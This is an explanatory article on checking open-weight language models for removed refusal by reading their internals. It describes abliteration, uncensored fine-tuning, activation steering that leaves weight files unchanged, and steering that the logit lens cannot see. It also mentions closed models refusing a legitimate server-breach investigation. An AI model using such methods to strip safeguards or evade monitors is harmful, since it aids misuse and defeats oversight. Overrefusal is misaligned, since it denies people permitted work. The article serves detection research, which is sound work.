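# Checking open-weight language models for removed refusal by reading their internals

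## What refusal is inside a model and who can notice its removal

A large language model is a program that continues text. Its output depends on its weights, the billions of numbers that training adjusts. Some companies keep the weights on their own servers and give the public only the model's answers, as with ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini. Others, including Meta, Alibaba and DeepSeek, publish the weights. Anyone can download, run and change these open-weight models. A checkpoint is one saved set of a model's weights, as somebody uploaded or deployed it.

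Chat models are usually trained to decline requests that their developers consider harmful, a behaviour called refusal. Only the developer can change the weights of a closed model, but anyone who has the file of an open-weight model can remove refusal and pass the result on. The altered checkpoint has the same size and architecture as the original and writes about as well. Someone who receives it can run a behavioural test by sending it harmful requests and judging the answers. They can also inspect the weights or the numbers that the model computes while producing an answer, which takes some knowledge of how a prompt becomes a reply.

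### From prompt to token

A model first cuts its input into tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed vocabulary. For each token it looks up a vector, a list of some thousands of numbers. The vectors then pass through a stack of layers, a few dozen in a typical model, and each layer adds something to them. Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024), in *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*, write one layer's work as

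$$\tilde{\mathbf{x}}_i^{(l)} = \mathbf{x}_i^{(l)} + \text{Attn}^{(l)}(\mathbf{x}_{1:i}^{(l)}), \qquad \mathbf{x}_i^{(l+1)} = \tilde{\mathbf{x}}_i^{(l)} + \text{MLP}^{(l)}(\tilde{\mathbf{x}}_i^{(l)})$$

Here $\mathbf{x}_i^{(l)}$ is the vector at token position $i$ as it enters layer $l$. Attn stands for attention, the part of a layer that brings in information from earlier positions in the text. MLP stands for multilayer perceptron, a small network that works on one position at a time. The formula leaves out details such as how the model encodes word order.

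Each layer adds its output to the vector it receives rather than replacing that vector. The running total at each token position is the residual stream, and its value at a given layer and position, for a given input, is an activation. After the last layer, the model multiplies the final activation by a matrix called the unembedding to get one score, or logit, for every token in the vocabulary. The softmax function turns the logits into probabilities. The program then picks a token, appends it to the text and runs the whole stack again for the next one.

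Every layer adds to the same stream, so an activation from the middle of the model has the same dimensions as one from the last layer. An inspector can therefore apply the unembedding to the middle activation and see which words it already makes likely, a technique called the logit lens. An inspector can also compare the average activation on one set of prompts with the average on another, which is how researchers located refusal.

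### How refusal gets in and where it sits

A model that has only been trained to predict text from the internet has no particular tendency to refuse. Developers add one in later training. They may show the model examples of good answers, including refusals. They may also use reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains a second model on people's judgments of answers and uses its scores to train the first. *Uncensored AI in the Wild* (Sokhansanj, 2025) also describes direct preference optimisation, a shortcut that adjusts the weights directly from pairs of preferred and rejected answers. These methods all shape the model's answers without specifying where in the network refusal should sit.

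Arditi and colleagues went looking for the place in 13 open-weight chat models from five families (Qwen, Yi, Gemma, Llama 2 and Llama 3), with 1.8 to 72 billion parameters. They gave each model 128 harmful and 128 harmless instructions. Chat software wraps a user's message in a template, and a few fixed tokens of that template follow the message. At those tokens the model has processed the whole request and written none of its answer, so the researchers recorded the activations there. For each layer $l$ and each of these positions $i$ they computed

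$$\mathbf{r}_i^{(l)} = \frac{1}{|D_{\text{harmful}}|}\sum_{\mathbf{t}\in D_{\text{harmful}}} \mathbf{x}_i^{(l)}(\mathbf{t}) \;-\; \frac{1}{|D_{\text{harmless}}|}\sum_{\mathbf{t}\in D_{\text{harmless}}} \mathbf{x}_i^{(l)}(\mathbf{t})$$

where $\mathbf{t}$ is one instruction and the two sums run over the harmful set and the harmless set. The result is an arrow from the average harmless activation to the average harmful one. Its length gives the distance between the averages, and its direction is the candidate for a refusal direction. There are as many candidates as there are combinations of layer and position. The researchers kept one per model, the one that controlled refusal best on further instructions while disturbing other behaviour least.

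A difference between two averages proves little by itself, since any two sets of prompts will differ somewhere. The causal evidence that this direction mediates refusal comes from interventions. When Arditi and colleagues erased the component along this direction from the residual stream, models that had refused nearly all of 100 harmful instructions began to answer them. When they added the direction to the activations on harmless instructions, the models refused those. Gemma 7B, for example, refused to list three benefits of yoga on the ground that yoga can be dangerous.

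Each answer received two scores. The first was based on whether the answer contained stock refusal phrases such as "I'm sorry", and the second came from a separate model that classified the answer as safe or unsafe. The second score was necessary because an answer without such a phrase can still be nonsense or harmless.

Later work kept the finding but relaxed the claim that refusal is a single direction. *Refusal Direction is Universal Across Safety-Aligned Languages* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) describes refusal as a low-dimensional subspace that is "often well-approximated by a single vector". A subspace can contain several directions. If that description is right, a check of only one direction could find it missing in a model that still refuses some requests, or intact in a model that has lost refusal along another direction. The paper's experiments do not show how often either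 error happens, because they also worked with one vector at a time.

They did test whether a direction computed in one language works in others, using harmful and harmless prompts translated from English into 13 other languages. Erasing the English direction raised compliance with harmful requests in every language they tried. Directions from German, Chinese and Thai worked about as well, with compliance near or above 90% in the languages where the models normally refuse. The directions for different languages were roughly parallel, so an inspector who computes one from English prompts should learn something about the model's refusal in Korean too.

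In the same study, unaltered Llama 3.1 8B complied with 1.9% of the harmful prompts in English and 82.9% of them in Yoruba. The models often failed to separate harmful from harmless prompts in languages other than English, so the refusal signal was weak from the start. An unaltered model can therefore answer a harmful request because its activations barely reflect the harm, and someone who sees only the text can't tell this from removal.

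### Three ways to lose refusal

The oldest way to remove refusal is further training. Someone trains the released model on examples chosen to teach it to comply, or filtered to exclude refusals. The result is an uncensored fine-tune. How widely the training changes the weights depends on the method and the data. Sokhansanj cites a team that removed most of the safety training from a 70-billion-parameter model for under $200. Some fine-tuners train only a small set of additional weights, called an adapter, which they can merge into the checkpoint or publish as a separate file. If they publish it separately, the original file stays unchanged.

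Abliteration directly edits a model's weights so that the model can no longer write along its refusal direction. It requires no further training and no examples of harmful answers. The change is permanent and is stored in the weight file, so every copy of the file includes it.

In steering, the software that runs the model alters the activations during each pass, for instance by erasing the refusal direction. The model's file is unchanged, and refusal returns when the software stops doing this. Arditi and colleagues showed that erasing the direction this way is mathematically equivalent to the corresponding weight edit, so both give the same answers to the same prompts, and someone who reads only the answers can't tell which was used. Inspecting only the file will reveal the edit, if the check is good enough, but not the steering.

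These three differ from jailbreaking, where a user finds a wording that gets a harmful answer out of a model whose refusal is still in place. They overlap in practice. Sokhansanj tested several checkpoints whose makers had combined abliteration with further training, and one made by merging the weights of several models. A merged model can lack refusal because one of the original models did, even if the person who merged them removed nothing.

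Removing refusal leaves the rest of the model largely unchanged, so ordinary quality tests are of little use for detecting it. *The Safety Gap Toolkit* (2025) reports tests of Llama 3 models from 1 to 405 billion parameters, before and after removal. The original models typically complied with fewer than 5% of dangerous biology requests, and the altered models with up to 95%. Accuracy on WMDP-Bio, a test of hazardous biological knowledge, rose with model size from around 55% to around 85%, and removal did not change it significantly. Sokhansanj found slightly more broken output from modified models, with 2.6% of answers nonsensical and 0.6% failing outright, compared with none from unmodified models. With his 50 prompts, that is between one and two bad answers per model, which is too few to base a test on.

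### Who can look, and at what

Before release, the developer has the weights, the training record and an original that nobody else has touched, but no altered copy to compare it with, because nobody has made one yet. At this stage, the developer can at most establish how easily refusal could be removed. The University of Waterloo's *Major security weaknesses found in leading open AI models* reports that a team led by the university and the non-profit FAR.AI tested 21 leading open-weight models and found that all of them could be modified to bypass their safeguards.

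After releasing a model, the developer does not see the copies that people run. Others can still use the original as a reference model, the trusted version with which they compare a suspect checkpoint. CBS News' *Researchers asked AI models to help with terrorist operations* reports that Tech Against Terrorism, a British non-profit organisation, found that abliterated versions of popular models appear online less than three days after the originals. An abliterated version of one Alibaba model appeared after a day.

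The hosting platform is better placed to notice the removal. Hugging Face, the largest public repository, holds the suspect checkpoint and often the original it was made from. In principle, it could compare the two, or run the checkpoint and read its activations. It also sees the name, tags and description that the uploader supplied. It cannot see steering, which is not in the file, or what people do with a model after downloading it.

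It is less clear whether Hugging Face would want such a check. Stokel-Walker (2026) points out in *Hugging Face appears to be hosting a load of models* that the company's content policy bans models designed to disrupt systems, gain unauthorised access or generate malicious code. A missing refusal direction does not prove that a model was designed for any of these purposes. Yacine Jernite, the company's head of machine learning and society, told CBS News that "abliterated" should not be equated with "harmful". He gave an example from Hugging Face itself. When OpenAI's agents broke into its servers, advanced closed models refused to help investigate because they mistook the work for an attack, so the company turned to Chinese open-weight models. An internal check can show that a model's refusal is gone, but the platform must still decide whether that is a problem.

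A firm that deploys someone else's open-weight model probably has the most to gain from looking inside. It has the weights and runs the model on machines it controls, so it can record any activation. It also controls the software around the model and can rule out steering by reading that code. However, it may not know where the model came from. In 10a Labs' *Uncensored Open-weight Models* (2026), a survey of public repositories, 6.3% of the entries had a base model that the researchers could not identify, mostly because someone had repackaged a model under a custom name. For 21% of the original uncensored models, the metadata gave no sign of the technique used to make them. Without this information, a firm does not know which base model to compare with or which kind of alteration to expect.

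Repackaging causes a second difficulty. Most copies in circulation are quantised, meaning someone has rounded the weights to fewer bits so that the model fits on a laptop or consumer graphics card. Rounding changes many of the numbers in the file, whether or not anyone has altered the model's refusal.

A customer of an API, a service that runs the model remotely and returns its output, sees only text, so the behavioural test is the only check available. That test can mislead in several ways, most of all because of the system prompt, the standing instruction that a provider puts before every conversation. Arditi and colleagues ran their edited models on 159 harmful requests from HarmBench, a standard test set. The edited Llama 2 70B complied with 4.4% of them with its default system prompt and 62.9% without it. The unedited model complied with none when the prompt was in place. A customer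 using the edited model with that prompt would therefore see something close to normal refusal. The prompt made little difference to the edited Qwen 72B, which complied with nearly 80% either way. Providers can also filter the model's input or output, so a refusal may have nothing to do with the weights.

The opposite error is to suspect a model that nobody has altered. Sokhansanj sent his 50 unsafe prompts to 20 modified models and 5 unmodified ones. The modified models complied with 80.0% on average and the unmodified ones with 19.2%, but one of the unmodified models, a small DeepSeek model, complied with 39%. (An earlier preprint put the modified models at 74.1%, the figure that 10a Labs quote.) Tech Against Terrorism tested more than 130 models, and three in five failed its terrorism safety test, including every abliterated model. A model failed if it scored under 90 out of 100 or gave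 one complete, specific answer about a mass-casualty subject. A pass is therefore good evidence that a model has not been abliterated, at least if it was tested without a protective prompt or filter. A failure could reflect either weak safety training or deliberate removal of refusal, unless the score is as extreme as that of the abliterated Llama 3.1 8B, which got about 3 where the original got 97.

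Private users can run the model at home without an internet connection. They could carry out every check that a firm could, and nobody else can check their copies, but most have no reason to check because they chose the model precisely because it does not refuse. An NPR report of May 2026, which WXXI News carried as *These AI models are free, private, and will never say 'no'*, points out that developers of open-weight models cannot monitor what such users ask. The evidence about their use is anecdotal. For example, someone in a pro-ISIS chat room claimed to have researched explosives with an "uncensored" AI.

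### How many altered models there are

Several organisations have counted modified models on Hugging Face, and their totals differ a good deal because they counted different things.

| Source | Date of the count | What was counted | Number |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sokhansanj | 9 September 2025 | Repositories found by safety-related keywords, with "roleplay" among them | 8,608 |
| 10a Labs | January 2024 to early March 2026 | Original uncensored models | 3,471 |
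| 10a Labs | January 2024 to early March 2026 | Compressed copies of uncensored models | 8,164 |
| WXXI News | May 2026 | Abliterated models | over 6,000 |
| Stokel-Walker | July 2026 | Models tagged as abliterated, uncensored or made with a common removal tool | over 6,500 |
| CBS News | late September 2026 | Repositories advertising models as uncensored or without safeguards | over 29,000 |

The last two rows count different things, so they do not show that the number quadrupled in two months. The September figure comes from Tech Against Terrorism and covers anything advertised as uncensored, which is a broader criterion than three tags. Sokhansanj's keywords were also broad, and some role-play models in his set may have ordinary safety training. 10a Labs filtered more strictly, using a language model to sort 17,727 candidates and discarding 30.3% as false hits, but no human checked the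 sorting, so the error in their figures is unknown.

Growth is easier to establish within a single count. NPR reported 6,000 abliterated models, up from about 600 in 2024. 10a Labs found that producers published about 89 original uncensored models a month over the 22 months before November 2025 and about 338 a month over the four and a half months after. The increase followed the release of a tool that automated the weight edit, which had previously required some knowledge of how transformers, the networks behind these models, are built.

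These numbers are small relative to the whole platform. Hugging Face hosted over 2 million models when Sokhansanj made his count, so the 8,608 he found were less than half a percent. Their tracked downloads totaled 43.1 million, about as many as one popular unmodified model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct (38.4 million). Downloads are also a poor measure of how many people use a model, since one person may download the same file many times, and a single download can supply a service with thousands of customers.

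Copies are the larger problem for anyone hoping to check models one at a time. 10a Labs found an average of 2.4 compressed copies for each original, and three accounts had made 52% of the copies. One of those accounts has since disappeared from Hugging Face, but copies of the models it published remain elsewhere. Checking one checkpoint is of limited use if the result does not also apply to rounded and renamed versions of the same weights.

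All of these counts come from searches for names, tags and descriptions in which uploaders said that refusal had been removed. Judging by Sokhansanj's 20 test models, such claims are mostly true. The counts omit checkpoints whose makers removed refusal without saying so, and nobody knows how many there are. An internal check would matter most for these undisclosed models, because the labels already identify the others.

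Commercial services have begun to offer altered models that people can use without downloading them. In October 2025, Sokhansanj found only one uncensored model among the 529 on OpenRouter, a marketplace for API access. The survey by 10a Labs describes Venice.ai, which commissioned its own uncensored version of a Mistral model and sells access to it alongside mainstream models. At the end of August 2026, a start-up named Abliteration launched a model built on GLM-5.3, an open-weight model from the Chinese laboratory Z.ai, with the refusal mechanism edited out. The model is advertised as one that "doesn't say no", but according to Gizmodo's *While AI Industry Frets Over Safeguards, One Company Is Building a Model*, it still declines to write about child sexual abuse or self-harm, so a tester who picks those subjects will see refusals. Customers use it through a browser or an API, and the company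 has no robust identity checks yet, according to SC Media's *Abliteration.ai launches service for uncensored AI models*, which cites a TechCrunch report. The company also offers a moderation layer that lets customers add their own guardrails.

Other developers build on such services. 10a Labs found 77 public code repositories that use Venice.ai's API or the model it commissioned, including chatbots, coding assistants and security tools. Developers who call the API cannot inspect the model's weights through it, and neither can the people who use their tools.

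## Reading refusal with the logit lens

The logit lens comes from nostalgebraist's *interpreting GPT* (2020), a blog post about GPT-2. It requires only a model and a prompt, with no training or labelled examples. Refusal is a natural target because chat models mostly refuse in stock phrases. If a refusal is coming, words such as "sorry" should move up the lens's list of likely next words before the model writes them.

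### From an activation to a ranked list

The procedure applies the model's own last step too early. The inspector picks a layer and a token position, runs the prompt and records the activation $\mathbf{h}$. For refusal the usual position is the last one before the answer, since the activation there leads to the answer's first token. The inspector then computes

$$z(\mathbf{h}) = W_U\,\phi(\mathbf{h})$$

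Here $\phi$ is the model's final normalisation. In many current models, it divides the vector by the root mean square of its entries, which brings every vector to the same size, and then multiplies each entry by a learned factor. $W_U$ is the unembedding matrix, which has one row per token. A token's logit is the dot product of its row with the normalised activation, which is the sum of the products of their matching entries. The inspector then sorts the tokens by logit or applies the softmax to get probabilities.

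Take a toy model with vectors of two numbers and a vocabulary of three tokens, and suppose the normalised activation is (2, 1).

| Token | Row of the unembedding | Logit | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sorry | (1, 0) | 2 × 1 + 1 × 0 = 2 | 0.51 |
| The | (0.5, 0.5) | 2 × 0.5 + 1 × 0.5 = 1.5 | 0.31 |
| Sure | (0, 1) | 2 × 0 + 1 × 1 = 1 | 0.19 |

"Sorry" comes first, so at this layer the toy model leans towards an apology. (The probabilities add up to 1.01 because of rounding.)

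The largest model in nostalgebraist's post, a version of GPT-2, has 48 layers, vectors of 1,600 numbers and a vocabulary of 50,257 tokens. Repeating the procedure at every layer gives one guess per layer for each position in the text. After "We train GPT-3, an aut", an early guess was "oreceptor", and the guesses settled on the correct "oregressive" in later layers. The top guess leaves out how all the other tokens scored, so nostalgebraist also tracked the rank of the model's final prediction at each layer. That token often ranked near the top by the middle layers, even when another token was still first.

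The arithmetic is simple but easy to apply to the wrong vector. In *Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models*, a study of how small models respond to questions they cannot answer, Kazei (2026) points out that the activation his software stored for the last layer was already normalised. Normalising such a vector again applies the learned factors twice and distorts the ranking.

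### Why early layers read badly

In GPT-2, nostalgebraist found that the guesses typically improved from the first layers to the last, starting sometimes as nonsense, then becoming words of roughly the right kind, then better and better candidates. The design of a transformer doesn't guarantee this. The unembedding was trained on the output of the last layer, so it gives meaningful results for a middle layer only if that layer stores information in the same coordinates.

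The post gives two reasons why a model's layers often keep the same coordinates. Each layer adds to the vector it receives, so leaving the coordinates alone is easiest to learn. Training also usually penalises large weights, which favours many small changes over a few big ones. But nostalgebraist also describes a hypothetical model whose layers each rotate the vector before doing anything else and undo the effect later. The lens would return gibberish, even though the model would lose no information and give exactly the same answers as it would without the rotations.

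The toy model shows how misleading that can be. A quarter turn takes (2, 1) to (−1, 2), which changes the logits to −1 for "Sorry", 0.5 for "The" and 2 for "Sure". Through the lens, the model appears about to comply. But if a later layer rotates the vector back, the model still outputs "Sorry".

In *Eliciting Latent Predictions from Transformers with the Tuned Lens*, Belrose, Ostrovsky and colleagues (2023) found that the logit lens gave no plausible predictions for the BLOOM and GPT-Neo models. On one sample text, its readings of the 2.7-billion-parameter GPT-Neo model were uninterpretable before layer 21. The researchers attribute part of the problem to representational drift, in which different layers may represent the same feature differently.

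Their remedy, the tuned lens, inserts a small learned correction for each layer $\ell$:

$$z_\ell(\mathbf{h}) = W_U\,\phi(A_\ell\,\mathbf{h} + \mathbf{b}_\ell)$$

The matrix $A_\ell$ can rotate and stretch the activation, and the vector $\mathbf{b}_\ell$ can shift it. According to *Tuned Lens*, the documentation of the accompanying software, training adjusts each correction to bring its prediction as close as possible to the model's final output. It does this by minimizing the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how much one probability distribution differs from another. Training doesn't change the model's own weights.

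If an inspector trains one set of corrections on a suspect checkpoint and another on the original, a difference between the readings could come from either the models or the corrections. Using one set for both avoids this problem but assumes that the alteration didn't change the model's internal coordinates. The studies of refusal described below all used the plain logit lens. Their main results come from late layers, where the plain lens works best, so the lack of corrections limits them less.

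The logit lens can miss information even in a model it reads well. In another of nostalgebraist's examples, GPT-2 correctly repeated the word "plasma" from earlier in the text, but "plasma" ranked low until the very last layers. The model must have carried the word in a form that the unembedding could not pick up. Similarly, a model may have registered something objectionable in a request even if "sorry" ranks low in a middle layer.

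### Turning the list into a refusal score

A ranked list of tens of thousands of tokens is hard to compare across prompts or models. Weng, He and colleagues (2026), in *Attention Sees, MLP Refuses*, reduce it to one number by setting a list of refusal tokens $\mathcal{R}$ against a list of compliance tokens $\mathcal{C}$. They call the result the refusal evidence score:

$$\text{RES}(\mathbf{h}) = \log\sum_{r\in\mathcal{R}} e^{z_r(\mathbf{h})} \;-\; \log\sum_{c\in\mathcal{C}} e^{z_c(\mathbf{h})}$$

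Softmax divides every exponential by the same total, which cancels in the subtraction. The score is therefore the logarithm of the ratio of the refusal tokens' total probability to the compliance tokens' total probability. In the toy model, where "Sorry" is the only refusal token and "Sure" is the only compliance token, the score is 2 − 1 = 1, which means that refusal is about 2.7 times as likely as compliance. "The" is in neither list, so it doesn't affect the score.

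The refusal list is "I", "Sorry", "sorry", "cannot", "can't", "unable", "apologize" and "won't". The compliance list is "Sure", "sure", "Here", "here", "First", "To", "Step" and "Let's". Many helpful answers begin with "I", so the score for a single prompt means little. Weng and colleagues mostly report differences in score between a set of 100 harmful requests from the public test set JailbreakBench and a set of 100 harmless requests with closely matched wording.

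They also break the score down by component. The refusal writing of an attention or MLP component is the change in the score when its output is added to the residual stream. If the toy model's next MLP moved the normalised activation from (2, 1) to (3, 1), the score would rise from 1 to 2, so the MLP's refusal writing would be 1. Each change is measured from the score after the previous component, so the changes from the first layer to the last add up to the total change in the score.

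In Llama 3.1 8B, the MLPs together added 12.3 more to the score for harmful prompts than for harmless ones, and attention contributed almost nothing to the difference. The final scores also differed by 12.3, because the measured position holds the same template token for every request and both kinds of prompt therefore start from the same score. Since the score is a logarithm, the odds of a refusal token over a compliance token were typically about 200,000 times higher for the harmful prompts.

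A large value might not be specific to refusal, because late MLPs might write strongly in every direction and so separate the logits of any two lists of words. To test this, Weng and colleagues replaced their lists with 16 pairs of control lists of the same size. Eight pairs contained random tokens. The other eight contained random tokens matched to the originals by the length of their unembedding rows, since a longer row produces larger logits. The researchers then divided the positive refusal writing on the real lists by the median for the controls. A ratio near 1 would mean that the effect was not specific to refusal words.

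They ran the comparison on 18 pairs of models from the Qwen, Llama and Gemma families. Each pair consisted of a base model and the chat model trained from it. For the MLPs, the ratio was 1.10 in the base models and 4.20 in the chat models, and it rose in every pair. For attention, it went from 0.77 to 1.63. So the score picks up something specific to refusal vocabulary, and chat training adds most of it. They ran the controls on the output of whole components across a set of prompts, so someone who scores individual activations would have to run the same random lists on those activations to know how large a score can arise by chance.

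Weng and colleagues also tested whether the components behind the score affect the answer. They ran a harmless prompt and replaced some of the attention outputs with those from a matching harmful prompt. Gemma 4 12B then refused 58 of 100 harmless requests, up from 14. When they also restored the original outputs of some later MLPs, refusals fell to 16. In Qwen3 8B, refusals similarly rose from 11 to 39, then fell to 14. In Qwen3.5 9B they barely changed, at 29, 29 and 31, so these components don't affect refusals equally in every model.

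The choice of word list affects the size of the score more than the pattern. Weng and colleagues repeated part of the work on three models with other lists. One had only "I" on the refusal side. Two more came from each model's own answers, using tokens that appeared in the first eight positions of refusals but rarely in compliant answers. With every list, the MLPs of the chat model wrote more refusal than those of the base model. But the total for Qwen3 8B was 16.7 with the standard lists and 7.2 with one of the other lists, so a threshold set with one list can't be used with another. An auditor can also derive a list from a model's answers only if that model still refuses, so the list for a suspect checkpoint would have to come from the reference model.

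Any list of words misses refusals phrased in other ways. *Refusal-Gated Decoding* (Howard, Su and colleagues, 2026) checked the refusals of seven open-weight models against a list of known openings. The list missed 20.3% of the refusals by Qwen2.5 7B and 2.5% of those by Llama 3.1 8B. Most of the missed answers deflected the request, objected to it, or declined in unlisted words, such as "No, I cannot". A few began by offering help and declined later. These percentages don't apply directly to a lens score, which uses single tokens rather than whole phrases, but they suggest that the score will work much better on some models than on others.

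A refusal word at the start doesn't guarantee a refusal either. Qwen3 1.7B, the model that Kazei examined most closely, usually begins a refusal with "As of my knowledge cutoff". He forced it to begin with "As" on 30 questions that it had previously answered wrongly. It refused 11 of them and answered the others, with sentences such as "As of 2024, the film was directed by ...". These were factual questions rather than harmful requests, and an opening apology may make a refusal more likely than "As" does. Still, the refusal score only indicates how an answer is likely to begin, so a behavioural test is needed to establish whether the model actually refuses.

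### The profile of an intact model

Howard and colleagues traced individual refusal words through the 28 layers, or blocks, of the chat model Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. They used 17 harmful requests that the model refused, each time with an answer beginning "I'm sorry, but I". The word "sorry" was the top prediction in none of the 17 answers at block 18, in 14 at block 22 and in all of them by block 23. They also traced the word that starts the refusal itself, which was "cannot" or the first part of "can't" or "don't". It was the top prediction in none of the answers at block 18, in 10 at block 22 and in 15 at the last block.

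The reading comes from the position just before "sorry", the third token of the answer, when the model has already written "I" and "'m". At the last position of the prompt, the model's top prediction after the final layer is "I", the token it writes next. An inspector who looks there for "sorry" as the top prediction will not find it, even though the model is about to refuse.

Whether a model will refuse can be predicted earlier than the words it will use to refuse. Howard and colleagues trained a simple classifier on activations from the last token of the prompt, labelled by whether the model went on to refuse. Its AUROC, the probability that it scores a randomly chosen refused prompt above a randomly chosen answered one, was between 0.992 and 0.996 on all seven models. A score of 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. The layer at which "sorry" becomes the top-ranked token is therefore not the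 layer at which refusal is determined, and Howard and colleagues warn against reading it that way. The classifier needs labelled examples, which the logit lens does not.

The late appearance of "sorry" in this one model fits what Weng and colleagues found across 18 pairs of base and chat models. The last quarter of the layers contributed a median of 64% of the MLPs' positive refusal writing in the chat models, against 23% in the base models. But only the chat models received the prompts in their usual template. When they gave both models in six of the pairs the same plain text, the chat model still had more refusal writing than the base model in all six, but the share in the last quarter was higher in only two. The total amount of refusal writing is therefore a more dependable sign of refusal training than where in the network it occurs.

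The amount also depends heavily on how the prompt is formatted, as three of the six pairs show.

| Model pair | Base model, plain text | Chat model, plain text |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 1.1 | 6.2 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 4.9 | 14.7 |
| Qwen3.5 9B | 0.7 | 1.1 |

Each figure is the MLPs' total refusal writing for harmful prompts minus that for harmless ones. Llama's chat model scored 6.2 on plain text and 12.3 with its own template. In the Qwen3.5 pair, the model trained to refuse and the one without that training scored almost the same on plain text. Qwen2.5's base model scored nearly as high as Llama's chat model. No universal value therefore marks an intact model. A reading can be interpreted only by comparing it with one from the reference model, taken with the same prompts, template and word lists.

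In models that reason before they answer, an inspector who measures a few tokens too early could mistake an intact model for an altered one. Weng and colleagues found little refusal writing a quarter, half and three quarters of the way through the reasoning of six Qwen3 and Qwen3.5 models, but a median of 16.8 immediately before the first visible token of the answer. With reasoning switched off, it reached 13.9 at the same point. Even with reasoning off, Qwen3's template inserts an empty reasoning block, so the assistant's turn starts before the answer does. In the two Qwen3 models they tested for this, the total rose by 2.6 to 20.0 between the start of the turn and the start of the answer, depending on the model and the word list.

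The wording of a request can also make an unaltered model look as if its refusal has been removed. Weng and colleagues tested unaltered models with harmful requests that four automated techniques had reworded to get past refusal. In the three models they plotted, refusal writing was weak for three of the techniques. For the fourth, which succeeded less often, it stayed close to the level for plainly worded requests. Plainly worded requests are therefore better for an inspection, since a low score on a reworded request may be due to the rewording rather than to removed refusal.

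### Reading a direction instead of an activation

The same formula works on any vector of the right length, including one that never occurs as an activation, such as a refusal direction. This is a vocabulary projection, and it answers a different question. An activation contains everything that the model has computed at that position, and the lens shows which words the whole of it favours. A direction is only a candidate ingredient. Because the normalisation removes a vector's length,

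$$\lim_{\alpha\to\infty} W_U\,\phi(\mathbf{h}+\alpha\mathbf{v}) = W_U\,\phi(\mathbf{v})$$

Projecting the direction $\mathbf{v}$ gives the logits that the model would approach if someone added enough of $\mathbf{v}$ to the last activation $\mathbf{h}$ to make the rest of $\mathbf{h}$ negligible. At realistic strengths, what is already in $\mathbf{h}$ also affects the logits.

The words also depend on how the inspector obtained the direction. Kazei put 784 factual questions to Qwen3 1.7B, which declined 147 of them and answered 402 wrongly. He then derived two directions from the activations at the end of the prompt. The first was the weights of a linear classifier trained to tell coming refusals from coming wrong answers. Its ten highest-scoring tokens were all forms of "as", including Chinese equivalents, and "there" ranked 11th. These are the model's two most common ways to begin a refusal.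 The second was the mean activation on refusals minus the mean on wrong answers, the same operation that Arditi and colleagues used to find their refusal directions. "As" still ranked first, but it was the only token in the top ten of both lists, and the words around it now included "current", "currently" and "present".

The cosine between the two directions was 0.46, where 1 means the same direction and 0 a right angle. That corresponds to an angle of 63 degrees. They differ because the groups differ in more than refusal. All the refusals concerned recent events, so the difference of means also picked up the topic. A trained classifier discounts dimensions in which activations vary a lot within each group, and it comes close to

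$$\Sigma^{-1}\left(\bar{\mathbf{h}}_{\text{refusal}} - \bar{\mathbf{h}}_{\text{wrong}}\right)$$

where the bars denote means and $\Sigma$ is the covariance matrix, which records that variation. Kazei did not test whether his directions have anything to do with refusals of harmful requests. The statistical problem is general, though. A difference of means between harmful and harmless prompts could just as well project to words about weapons or drugs, and an auditor who sees no apologies in the list shouldn't conclude that the direction has nothing to do with refusal.

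The words a direction projects to also don't reliably show what it does. Kazei examined directions from a sparse autoencoder, a separate network that breaks activations down into many reusable components. One of them projected to "Sorry" and "Oops" and was active in 97% of the refusals, yet the model's refusals did not contain those words. When he added this direction to the model's activations, none of the 60 answers began with either word. At the stronger setting, 13 of 30 began with "There".

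Conversely, a direction can have an effect without favouring any words. In the toy model, the vector (1, 1) gives "Sorry", "Sure" and "The" a logit of 1 each, so its projection shows no preference. Adding it to an activation in a middle layer still changes the input to every later layer, and those layers may then raise the logit of "Sure".

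## Steering that the logit lens does not show

An auditor who relies on the logit lens assumes that anything that changes a model's answer will also change the words near the top of the lens's list. The toy model's vector (1, 1) shows how this could fail. In *Steerable but Not Decodable*, Nadaf (2026) compared steering with the lens on twelve short language tasks in six models. In some cases, steering produced correct answers where the lens had shown none at any layer. Nadaf warns that safety monitoring with vocabulary projections may miss this kind of steering entirely, but the warning goes further than the paper's measurements, and refusal was not among the tasks tested.

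### How a vector can act without moving a logit

Suppose that the toy model's activations have a third coordinate, and that every row of its unembedding has a zero in that place. The third coordinate then contributes nothing to any logit. Someone steers the model in a middle layer by adding (0, 0, 3) to the activation (2, 1, 0). A later layer adds (−2, 2, 0) whenever the third coordinate is high. Leaving out normalisation, the logits are:

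| Stage | Activation | Sorry | The | Sure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before steering | (2, 1, 0) | 2 | 1.5 | 1 |
| After steering | (2, 1, 3) | 2 | 1.5 | 1 |
| After the later layer | (0, 3, 3) | 0 | 1.5 | 3 |

Projecting the steering vector (0, 0, 3) onto the vocabulary gives zero for every token, so the logit lens shows no change between the two layers, and "Sorry" still ranks above "Sure". The later layer then responds to the third coordinate and raises "Sure" above "Sorry". The lens shows the change from that layer onwards, because the change has reached the coordinates that the unembedding uses.

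Gupta (2026), in *The Depth of Deception Steering*, a mathematical manuscript, writes these two routes as separate terms. Adding a small vector $\mathbf{v}$ in a middle layer changes the final logits by approximately

$$\Delta z \approx \underbrace{\tilde{W}_U\,\mathbf{v}}_{\text{direct}} + \underbrace{\tilde{W}_U M\,\mathbf{v}}_{\text{indirect}}$$

Here $\tilde{W}_U$ is the unembedding combined with the effect of the final normalisation, and $M\mathbf{v}$ is everything the later layers add in response to $\mathbf{v}$. The direct term exists because the residual stream carries $\mathbf{v}$ unchanged to the end. A vocabulary projection of $\mathbf{v}$ reflects only this term. In the toy model, the direct term is zero for all three tokens, and the indirect term is −2 for "Sorry", 0 for "The" and 2 for "Sure".

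One remedy is to include the formula's indirect term in the reading. *an exploration of the j lens*, a post on the forum LessWrong, describes a lens that does this by averaging how the later layers carry a direction to the logits across many contexts. Averaging loses what the later layers do only in particular contexts, so the lens would detect the toy model's later layer if that layer responded in most texts, but not if it responded only to one kind of request.

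Real models have hardly any directions that are completely invisible to the logit lens. Gupta proves that if the unembedding has as many independent rows as a vector has entries, every nonzero vector changes at least one logit. Llama 2 7B almost certainly meets this condition, with 32,000 rows for vectors of 4,096 numbers. The toy model does not, because its three rows span only two dimensions. There is one small exception in real models: stretching the last activation along its own direction changes no logits, because the final normalisation removes its length. An "unread" direction in a real model is therefore one that the unembedding turns into small changes across many logits, though later layers may respond to it strongly.

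### Twelve tasks on six models

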